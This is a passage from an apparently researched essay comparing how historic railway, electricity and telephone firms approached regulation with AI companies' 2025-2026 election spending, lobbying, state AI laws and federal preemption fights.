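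Railway managers could also accept regulation without having sought it. Bradley, in *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko*, points out that railways held state charters and had public duties from the start, so their managers could hardly claim to run purely private businesses. The historian Maury Klein, quoted on the free-market blog MasterResource, concluded that other scholars had "pretty thoroughly demolished" Kolko's version of capture. That verdict is fair for the claim that railways got the law they wanted, but Kolko was right that many of them wanted a federal commission. The final Act was a compromise that gave them the commission but not the pools they wanted.

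### When the law began to bind

The railways fought hardest when Congress threatened to make the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) effective. In 1905 Samuel Spencer, president of the Southern Railway, ran a secret campaign to place favourable articles in newspapers. Journalists exposed it, which strengthened the reformers' case. Doezema's *Railroad Regulatory Leadership in the Progressive Era* describes another blunder in 1910, when railways filed for higher rates while Congress was debating whether to let the ICC block them. The ICC then kept rates so low that they fell in real terms until the First World War.

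This sequence fits the prediction that firms put little effort into fighting rules that constrain them only weakly. While the courts kept the ICC weak, a lawsuit was cheaper than a national campaign. The Pennsylvania Railroad's support for the 1903 law is an exception. It lobbied for stricter enforcement because the offenders were other railways and its own largest customers.

The railways took a long time to agree that they wanted a single regulator. By 1916 they had chosen one spokesman for congressional hearings and decided to seek an end to state regulation, but Doezema thinks they were too divided to have done this ten years earlier. His earlier study of two railway journals, *Railroad Management and the Interplay of Federal and State Regulation, 1885–1916* (1976), questions whether managers had ever generally wanted one national system in place of state controls. In later decades the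 ICC did protect the industry. With the railways' support, Congress gave it authority over road haulage in 1935, which it used to restrict the number of competing trucking firms.

### Insull's bargain

Early power stations could serve only the surrounding streets, because direct current lost too much voltage over distance. City councils decided who could lay wires under those streets. Some demanded bribes by threatening to let in a rival, and in many states councils could cut a company's rates once its contract ended. A power station is worth little anywhere else, so its owner had few good alternatives to accepting a council's terms.

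In 1898 Samuel Insull, who ran the Chicago Edison Company and was president of the electricity industry's trade association, proposed that state commissions set prices at cost plus a reasonable profit and that each company get an exclusive territory. He argued that two sets of wires on one street were wasteful and that lenders would charge a protected company less interest. Many of his colleagues disliked price controls, and the association came to support the plan only about a decade later, when more cities were considering buying out their power companies.

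Technology strengthened his case. Alternating current could travel much further, so companies built larger plants. Lyon and Wilson (2012) calculate in *Capture or contract?* that by 1917 a plant of efficient size could supply a third of the people in an average state. No city could sensibly regulate such a plant alone. Wisconsin and New York passed influential regulatory laws in 1907, according to the Cato Institute. Wisconsin's commission could fix rates, approve new plants and keep out competitors by refusing them a certificate of "public convenience and necessity". Another 22 states adopted regulation between 1911 and 1915.

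### What regulation did to electricity prices

In 1962, George Stigler and Claire Friedland tested economists' long-held assumption that state commissions kept electricity prices down. About a third of the states had not yet adopted regulation by 1920, so Stigler and Friedland could compare prices in regulated and unregulated states in the early 1920s. After controlling for income, urban population, fuel prices and the share of hydroelectric power, they found that prices were less than 5 percent lower in the regulated states, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

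The result made economists far more sceptical about regulation, but it was wrong. In an essay for Chicago Booth Review (1993), Sam Peltzman explained that the data coded regulated states as 10 instead of 1, which made the estimated effect ten times too small. The calculation also used common logarithms instead of natural ones, which shrank the estimate by a further factor of 2.3. Together, these errors would have made a price cut of 25 percent look like a cut of little more than 1 percent. When Peltzman repeated the analysis on the original data, regulation appeared to lower prices by about a quarter and raise output by more than half, though the corrected estimate is still statistically weak.

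The comparison had another problem, because companies in "unregulated" states still had contracts with cities. In *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry*, Jarrell (1978) therefore studied the change from city to state control. The first states to create commissions had competition and low prices, whereas commissions meant to protect customers from monopoly prices should have appeared first where prices were highest. Jarrell reported that prices and profits then began to rise, though Lyon and Wilson describe his result as prices that fell more slowly than in other states.

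Higher prices need not mean that the companies had captured their regulators. If corrupt councils had been holding rates too low to pay for new plants, fairer treatment would also have raised prices. Lyon and Wilson therefore looked at investment. Companies with a fairer deal should build more power stations, while companies exploiting a monopoly should restrict supply and build fewer. Using census data for every fifth year from 1902 to 1937, they estimated

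y_it = X_it β + δD_it + ε_it

Here y is the growth in private generating capacity in state i over five years, D equals 1 if a state commission was in effect, and X is a set of controls such as urban growth and existing capacity. The coefficient δ should be positive if commissions brought fairer treatment and negative if they were captured.

The estimated effects of state regulation on capacity growth were negative. In the preferred version, which also lets the effect vary with urban growth, capacity grew by an average of 117 percent every five years without state regulation, and by 51 percentage points less with it. The results imply that an average regulated state would have had 75 percent more capacity in 1937 without regulation. The figure is 195 percent for fast-growing California and 2 percent for New Hampshire.

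Such large effects call for caution because the simplest version, which did not adjust for permanent differences between states, found no reliable effect. A commission could also reduce investment by stopping companies from building duplicate plants, although Lyon and Wilson found that output grew more slowly too. Upadhyaya and Mixon (1995), in *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity*, used data over time and likewise concluded that regulators responded more to companies than to customers. These results are hard to reconcile with Peltzman's correction, in which regulation raised output. The companies clearly wanted state commissions and prospered under them, but it is still uncertain whether their customers paid more as a result.

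### Holding companies and the law of 1935

Electric companies soon outgrew the states too. A *holding company* owns shares in other companies, and an investor who stacked several of them could control a large company with little money. Suppose a power company worth $100 million raised half its money from bonds, a quarter from non-voting shares and a quarter from voting shares. Half of the voting shares would cost $12.5 million. If a holding company financed in the same way bought them, an investor could control that holding company with about $1.6 million. With one more holding company on top, the investor could control the whole structure with about $200,000.

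State commissions could inspect the power company but had little authority over a holding company based elsewhere. The holding company charged its subsidiaries for loans, engineering and management, and customers paid those charges in their bills. In 1927 the Supreme Court also ruled that Rhode Island could not set the price of electricity sold to a company in Massachusetts. No federal agency could set it either, as had been the case with the *Wabash* ruling.

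The industry tried to keep things that way by influencing public opinion. From 1919 it set up information committees, beginning in Illinois under Insull. The committees gave newspapers ready-made articles, paid university teachers and pressed schools to drop textbooks that favoured public ownership. When senators demanded an inquiry in 1928, the industry lobbied for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to run it, because it expected milder treatment than a Senate committee would give. But the FTC spent seven years on the inquiry and published the industry's own letters and accounts in dozens of volumes.

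In 1932 Insull's companies collapsed and cost investors over $2 billion, according to Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. Three years later Congress debated a law to break up most of the large holding companies. The industry spent heavily to stop it, and members of Congress received huge numbers of telegrams opposing the bill. A Senate inquiry found that agents for one company had sent many of them in people's names without their consent. Congress passed the law in August 1935 with its central provision only slightly weakened, and a companion law put interstate wholesale sales of electricity under federal control. Sixty years later, White (1996) still described electricity as one of the most tightly regulated parts of the American economy.

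### Telephones and the Pentagon

Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and by 1907 independent companies had about half of US telephones. Customers of one company often could not call customers of another, so many businesses paid for two telephones. Theodore Vail became president of AT&T, the parent of the Bell companies, in 1907. He wanted a single national network and accepted that the public was entitled to regulate a company without competitors.

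Two unconnected networks with 1,000 customers each allow about 1 million pairs of people to talk to each other, while one network with 2,000 allows about 2 million. This made Vail's case for a single network persuasive. But rival companies can provide the same benefit by connecting their lines, so this benefit did not require AT&T to own everything.

In December 1913, to avoid an antitrust case, AT&T's vice-president Nathan Kingsbury promised that the company would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines, and stop buying competitors without federal approval. Washington accepted this compromise, known as the Kingsbury Commitment, which let AT&T remain dominant. In 1921 Congress allowed telephone companies to merge despite antitrust law if the Interstate Commerce Commission agreed.

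In August 1918 the federal government took control of the telephone system as a wartime measure and put the Post Office in charge. AT&T's managers went on running it, and the government guaranteed the company's income. The postmaster general raised long-distance rates and introduced a fee for new connections. Several states objected, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1919, so AT&T got increases that it would otherwise have had to request from dozens of state commissions. Nationalisation had done AT&T's shareholders little harm by the time the government returned the network in July 1919.

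AT&T later benefited from structural power. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate it from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. Western Electric also made missile systems and managed Sandia, a laboratory that designed nuclear weapons. The Defense Department argued that a break-up would harm national security, and in 1956 the government settled. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its patents and stay out of unregulated businesses such as computing.

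The same argument failed after the Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the department to drop the case because the armed forces relied on AT&T's network, but William Baxter, who headed its antitrust division, refused. AT&T had also failed in 1976 to get Congress to pass a bill protecting its monopoly. In 1982 it agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which it did on 1 January 1984. The Pentagon still depended on AT&T, but by then firms such as MCI were carrying long-distance calls by microwave radio, which greatly weakened the claim that only one company could run the network.

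### Which regulator a company prefers

| Industry | What it wanted | How it tried to get it | What it got | What limited its influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Land, loans, legal pools | Shares for legislators, lobbying, lawsuits | Subsidies, and a commission without pools | Control of rates from 1906, then competition from trucks |
| Electricity | Protected territories, freedom for holding companies | An offer to accept price controls, then publicity | Local monopolies under state commissions | The collapse of 1932 and the laws of 1935 |
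| Telephones | One national network under one company | Concessions and military work | A near-monopoly until 1984 | New competitors and an antitrust case |

Earlier infrastructure companies only sometimes wanted a single national regulator, even when they operated in many places. Electric companies moved from city to state regulation to escape city councils, then defended state regulation against federal intervention in 1935. Railways were divided for decades over whether they wanted a national regulator. What each level of government could do to a company and for it predicts its preference better than how widely it operated. Companies favoured a regulator that could protect them from rivals and local demands, as long as it could not see or control their whole business. If AI companies follow the same pattern, they should want federal preemption of state laws most while federal rules are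 weak.

Regulation added to state capacity when it gave officials information and the power to act on it. The National Archives counts the requirement that railways submit annual reports among the most successful parts of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. In 1906 Congress also let the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) prescribe how railways kept their accounts, so that it could compare costs between companies. The ICC became a model for many later agencies. But it could not set maximum rates for its first 19 years, and Congress took eight years to close the gap that the Supreme Court had opened in electricity regulation.

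These delays support the claim that governments can fall behind a new technology, but in each industry the government eventually caught up, usually after a scandal or a financial crash. Governments had time to do so because tracks and wires stayed in place.

### Are AI companies utilities?

A *utility* is a company that supplies an essential service and must offer it to everyone on fair terms, usually at prices that a regulator approves. The argument for treating AI companies as utilities is that other businesses increasingly depend on their models, as farmers and factories depended on railways and electricity. Brookings wants companies that receive public support to give everyone access to their computing power on equal terms. In *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, Bryson argues that they are and proposes that groups of countries regulate them by treaty.

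Like the older industries, AI has high fixed costs. Training a leading model costs a great deal before anyone uses it, and serving one more customer costs far less. But a railway could recover the cost of its track over decades, while a model loses much of its value within a year. Kshirsagar puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, though cloud companies generally assume five or six in their accounts. Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, but not nearly as long as railway track.

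High fixed costs do not automatically make an industry a *natural monopoly*, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two or more. In symbols, if C(q) is the cost of producing a quantity q, then

C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

for every way of dividing the market's total output between two companies. A second railway between two small towns nearly doubles the cost of serving them. A second leading AI model duplicates the cost of training too, but customers may gain more from having a choice, since models differ and rivals push one another to improve. Giving one supplier a protected territory, as Insull wanted for power companies, would remove that competition for little benefit.

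AI companies are also less tied to one place. Insull accepted price controls because his power stations could not leave Chicago, and he needed protection from the city council. An AI company can serve Chicago from a data centre in another state or country, so it has less to fear from a single council or legislature and less reason to offer price controls in return for protection. Bryson notes that electricity, railways and telephones could also have become international businesses, but governments kept them national, partly for security. AI companies already operate across borders, which makes any single country's rules easier to avoid.

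How quickly a technology changes affects what is left after a crash. Kshirsagar argues that railway and electricity investors often lost money while everyone else kept the benefits, because tracks and power stations outlasted the companies that built them. The owners also could not capture most of the gains, because regulators eventually limited their prices and because they could not see which farms or factories used the service most profitably and knew little about running them. An AI supplier faces no such price limits, can often learn from customers' usage which applications are succeeding, and may already sell competing software, though open-weight models are the main exception.

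These differences make fair-access rules more suitable for AI than the full utility bargain of fixed prices and protected territories. An AI supplier that competes with its own customers could favour its own products, much as railways favoured some shippers. Price controls would be harder to justify while several companies compete, and regulators would struggle to calculate a fair price for a model that may be out of date by the time they rule.

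### OpenAI and the federal guarantee

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help finance AI computing infrastructure. With a guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower cannot, so lenders charge less interest. On $100 billion of debt, a rate two percentage points lower would save the borrower $2 billion a year. The government would pay nothing unless the project failed, so such support is easy to overlook in a budget.

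After critics attacked the idea, Friar said she had meant that industry and government must each play their part in building industrial capacity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. But the previous month, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to data centres and other AI infrastructure.

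Railway companies were in a stronger position to seek federal support in 1862 than AI firms were in 2025. Congress wanted a line to the Pacific during the Civil War, and private investors would not pay for one without help. In 2025 investors were already financing data centres on an enormous scale, so the government had less reason to take on the risk. A loan guarantee would become more attractive to the government if private lending became scarce, especially if federal agencies by then relied on the borrower's models.

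Brookings argues that any such support should come with a duty to serve all customers on fair terms. The best time to ask for this is before the money is committed, when the company needs the government most. In 1862 the government bargained for cheap transport for itself, and Congress waited 25 years to deal with the rates farmers paid. The federal agencies that accepted chatbots for $1 in 2025 likewise got a good price for themselves. A guarantee would also cost the government money if strict regulation left the company unable to pay its debts, so officials who had backed a data centre might be slower to act against its owner.

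## What AI companies have spent on politics and what it achieved

In August 2025, OpenAI's president and two of the company's investors began funding a campaign to influence congressional elections. By the November 2026 midterms, super PACs focused on AI had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Several published totals are much higher because they include cryptocurrency companies' spending on the same elections.

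### Two networks with different aims

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, began its campaign in August 2025. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. It advocates light regulation and a single national standard for AI. It supports Democrats through its affiliate Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission.

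A rival network, Public First, started a few months later and wants stronger safeguards. It also has an arm for each party. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the network, restricted to educating the public about AI policy. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million himself. The restriction on Anthropic's gift may limit election spending less than it seems to, because a nonprofit that receives money for education can spend more of its other donations on elections.

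The two networks' positions are closer than their rivalry suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that both accept some regulation. Brad Carson, who runs Public First Action, said it would be natural to override state laws if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law. Leading the Future says it does not oppose all state laws.

Both networks followed the example of Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that built up a large fund and used it to oppose candidates who favoured strict regulation and support friendly candidates in both parties. CNBC puts its spending on the 2024 elections at $200 million and credits it with a law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. But President Trump also wanted that law, so the money may not have been decisive. AI groups have also run advertisements that hardly mention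 their industry. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports, for example, that American Mission spent about $372,000 promoting a congressional candidate as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". He won the nomination, but because the campaign promoted him on other grounds, his win is weak evidence of what voters think of AI.

The networks announced larger totals than official filings show. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026. Public First Action claimed $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). But in mid-August, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported that AI-focused PACs had raised $107 million. Part of the gap is probably money held by nonprofits,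 which do not have to name their donors.

These sums are small compared with the companies' value. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, so $79 million is about 0.004 percent of their combined value. AI companies' spending therefore raises the old question of why firms with so much at stake in government decisions spend so little on elections.

### The race against Alex Bores

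The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million (42 percent) on the Democratic primary for a safe congressional seat in Manhattan. One candidate was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. Sataua reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, which adds up to slightly more than Sledge's total of $21.3 million. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who wants AI regulated, spent another $3.3 million supporting Bores through a separate group.

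Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher, another assembly member. Lasher had co-sponsored the same law but faced no comparable attack, according to NPR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Unlike Bores, he also supported a moratorium on data centres, according to an article on the website of the advocacy group Encode. Leading the Future thus helped to defeat one supporter of regulation, but the winner was another supporter who might be worse for the industry. Its election-night statement did not mention Bores and stressed its support for "strong and smart guardrails".

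The result is weak evidence for the power of either side's money. The better-funded side lost, but Bores began in a crowded race, and NPR reports that the attacks seemed mainly to make him better known. Nobody can know how he would have done without them.

Molly White, who runs the spending tracker Tech Influence Watch, told NPR that one major aim of such spending was to send a message to other candidates. That warning can work even if the targeted candidate wins, because a state legislator who hopes to run for Congress may decide not to sponsor an AI bill. It can also fail, as it did with Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI money and won a state senate race, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

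### The retreat before November

After the primaries, Leading the Future largely withdrew from close contests. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races and had $34 million left. Sledge calculated that 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance experts told him that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

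A super PAC may also prefer primaries because, in a safe district, the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress, and far fewer people vote in it than in the general election. Spending on sure winners in the general election can earn goodwill cheaply. But neither reason explains why a network set up to influence Congress would leave so much money unspent while control of both houses was in doubt.

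The table shows AI money, excluding crypto money, in seven competitive November races. The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Some figures include spending on the same candidate's primary.

| Race | Network | Spending | Result for its side |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and an allied data-centre group | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
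| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Won |
| Florida, 25th district | Public First | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
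| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Won |

In these races, about 96 percent of the money from Leading the Future and its ally went to losing candidates, as did about two-thirds of Public First's. But party explains the results better than AI money does. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and the Republican lost in every race listed except Nebraska's. Most of the losing candidates might have lost no matter what AI groups spent.

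The evidence of a backlash against the industry itself is stronger. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four percentage points. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Those votes were at least as much about local electricity, water and land as about campaign money, so they do not prove that the spending caused the anger. But the spending did give candidates like Andrews a way to use that anger against an opponent.

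### Why win rates mislead

Super PACs often judge themselves by how many of their candidates win. By early July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had primaries still to come. Public First's candidates had lost only one of eleven races, Bores's. Many of the two groups' candidates were already likely to win.

Fairshake's results show that a high win rate can mean little, because a group can achieve one by backing favourites. A Fairshake spokesman claimed a success rate of roughly 92 percent in 2026, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). White counts wins in all 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If Fairshake had picked sides in the competitive races by coin toss, its expected total would have been nine wins there and 83 of 92 overall, or 90 percent.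 About half of the $154.5 million it spent backed candidates who lost.

The AI and crypto industries together spent about $250 million, of which about $170 million was crypto money. White found that they lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. But $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio's Senate race, so the losing total is almost useless as a measure of how AI groups did.

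Even a victory in a close race shows only that the preferred candidate took office. Researchers could learn more by comparing the votes on AI bills of legislators who narrowly won with a network's support and similar legislators who narrowly won without it. They could also follow the same legislators over time, as earlier research on business donations did. To detect the deterrent effect White describes, they would need to count the bills that legislators drafted but never introduced, or introduced in a weaker form, after the attack on Bores. The Congress elected in November does not convene until January 2027, so it has not yet voted on any bills.

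### What the groups and their critics conclude

Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although most of the Republicans Public First supported in close races also lost. Leading the Future could cite its primary record and Bores's defeat as successes. But according to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, told Fortune (2026) in June that it was too early to call any of the strategies a complete success or failure.

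The Campaign Legal Center, which favours stricter campaign-finance rules, considers the AI industry's political spending a threat to democracy whichever candidates win. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), it calculates that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. It argues that this money drowns out ordinary voters and that industries tend to get the policies they pay for. It wants fuller disclosure, stricter separation between super PACs and candidates, and eventually an end to unlimited election spending.

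The argument treats AI donors as one "influence operation", but the two largest networks spent millions against each other. In June, Fortune reported that groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million for groups favouring lighter regulation. The November results also weaken the argument, because voters rejected what the best-funded candidates and developers wanted.

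The Campaign Legal Center's case is stronger on the issues that AI donors don't fund. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. Neither network includes limiting data centres among its stated aims, so the largest AI donors argue over safety reports and federal standards, while data centre limits, which are much more popular, have no comparable sponsor. These limits still did well where voters could decide on them directly.

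The Center also argues that donations to Trump's 2025 inauguration brought the industry clear policy benefits. The administration moved towards what much of the industry wanted, but Trump had campaigned on removing Biden's AI rules before the donations. His government also blacklisted Anthropic, one of the industry's largest companies.

### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

American companies have to report their lobbying spending every quarter. OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years.

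The increase continued in the third quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Spending by the newer AI companies is therefore growing fast from a low base, but older technology firms still spend more.

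The filings also name the individual lobbyists. The campaign group Public Citizen counted more than 3,400 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, over twice as many as in 2022. But the filings leave out much of what a company does to gain influence, such as running publicity campaigns and hiring officials who do not register as lobbyists. In November 2026, for example, Fortune reported that OpenAI had hired former army secretary Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned from the Pentagon.

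In the European Union, technology companies influence policy almost entirely through lobbying. The EU has no super PACs, and countries such as France ban corporate donations to candidates. In October 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's lobbying spending at €151 million a year, up from €113 million two years earlier. The industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the number of members of the European Parliament. Meta spent the most, at about €10 million.

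These figures come from companies' own estimates in an EU register and cover the whole digital industry, so they can't be compared directly with American filings. But they do suggest that limits on election spending change how companies seek influence more than how much effort they put into it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. American companies had wanted looser rules, but the proposal can't be credited to their lobbying alone, because large European companies such as Airbus and Mistral had publicly asked for a two-year pause.

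### What happened to three state laws

California passed the first important state law on advanced AI after an earlier attempt failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers whose models caused catastrophic harm. OpenAI had opposed it, while Anthropic gave tentative support to an amended version. The replacement, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had accepted the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Legislators did not adopt that general exemption, but they dropped a requirement for independent audits from the bill. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it that September.

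The industry's gains are easier to see in New York because the legislature had already passed a stricter bill. The original RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul then persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting rules and reduce the penalties, including cutting that maximum to $1 million, which brought the law closer to California's. Leading the Future supported the final law but still spent $8 million against Bores, partly because he had wanted the stronger version.

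The election campaign cannot explain most of that change, because Hochul agreed to the new terms in December 2025, before Leading the Future had spent most of the money. Possible causes include ordinary lobbying, the threat of later spending and her own wish to match California's rules. Companies also did not get everything they might have wanted. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

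In the spring of 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected developers from some lawsuits over catastrophic harm if they published safety reports. In July the governor signed a different bill, SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of the largest developers. The audits begin in 2028. California had removed a similar requirement less than a year earlier, so that concession did not last long for companies that operate in both states.

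In March 2026, the AI and crypto industries spent millions on Democratic congressional primaries in Illinois and, as Fortune (2026) put it, "lost often". State legislators passed SB 315 soon afterwards. The primaries were for federal seats, so they are only indirect evidence about state politics, but the spending evidently did not deter the legislature from passing the bill.

### Repeated attempts at preemption

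Leading the Future and many technology companies argue that different laws in every state would slow development and help China. They have sought federal preemption of state AI laws, but every attempt in Congress has failed so far.

The Senate struck a ten-year ban on state AI rules from the 2025 budget bill. Forty state attorneys general and 260 state legislators had opposed the ban, according to Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget*. That autumn, Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI rules to the annual defence bill. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, gave up the attempt in early December, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

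Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other agencies to consider withholding some federal funds from states that had them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move since then and was still arguing in late November 2026 that neither a president nor an agency could erase state AI laws.

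In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Congress had not passed it or any other preemption law by early December.

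Proposals to suspend state AI laws have become less favorable to the companies. The first would have suspended them for ten years without adding federal rules, and the latest would do so for three years alongside some federal action. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, told CNBC that both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing". Scalise still wanted preemption to be the foundation of any AI law. Democrats will control the next Congress, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a future law will probably need stricter federal rules to pass.

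### How the predictions fared

The contest model led to predictions about how companies would behave if governments relied on AI or struggled to control its effects. The table compares some of these predictions with what happened.

| Prediction | Record in 2025 and 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Companies lobby together over general rules | Donors linked to OpenAI and Anthropic funded opposite sides | Fails |
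| Restrictive state laws lead companies to seek preemption | Repeated campaigns in Congress as states passed more laws | Holds |
| The threat of bans brings a burst of election spending | Spending fell before voters decided on data centres | Mostly fails |
| Companies that sell more to government become more active | Lobbying rose at OpenAI and Anthropic but not at Google or Microsoft | Unclear |
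| Companies lobby less against weakly enforced rules | The new state laws have hardly been enforced yet | Not tested |
| Thinly staffed legislatures copy more company text | Requires a comparison of bills with companies' drafts | Not tested |

The predictions were most clearly wrong that AI developers would share an interest in weaker rules. The companies split, and Anthropic's backers paid to defend state regulation. These backers may believe that AI is dangerous, or they may expect safety rules to hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic, and their spending is consistent with both motives.

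The failure over bans is less certain, because the companies that build data centres are not all donors to Leading the Future, and federal filings would not show everything they spent on state ballot measures. The model also allowed for visible spending to provoke opposition, and Leading the Future may have withdrawn from close races for that reason. But the model represented this reaction as a modest increase in the opponents' effort. In 2026 the unpopularity of AI seems to have made some election spending counterproductive. The model's formula cannot represent this, because in it extra spending always improves a side's chances.

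The effect of government contracts on AI companies' political spending is hard to isolate because the companies gained several reasons to spend more at the same time. Between 2024 and 2026, they grew rapidly, sold more to federal agencies, and faced new state laws and a more hostile public.

The Pentagon dispute is the closest thing to an experiment, because it abruptly reduced one company's federal business while others took over the work. NPR's figures for the first quarter of 2026 and Digi.no's for the first half imply that lobbying spending rose from the first quarter to the second by about 26 percent at Anthropic and 18 percent at OpenAI. Anthropic may have been trying to win back contracts, and OpenAI to protect new ones. But both were also lobbying on bills in Congress, where members had introduced at least 99 related to AI. A better test would need filings that separate lobbying on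 contracts from lobbying on legislation.
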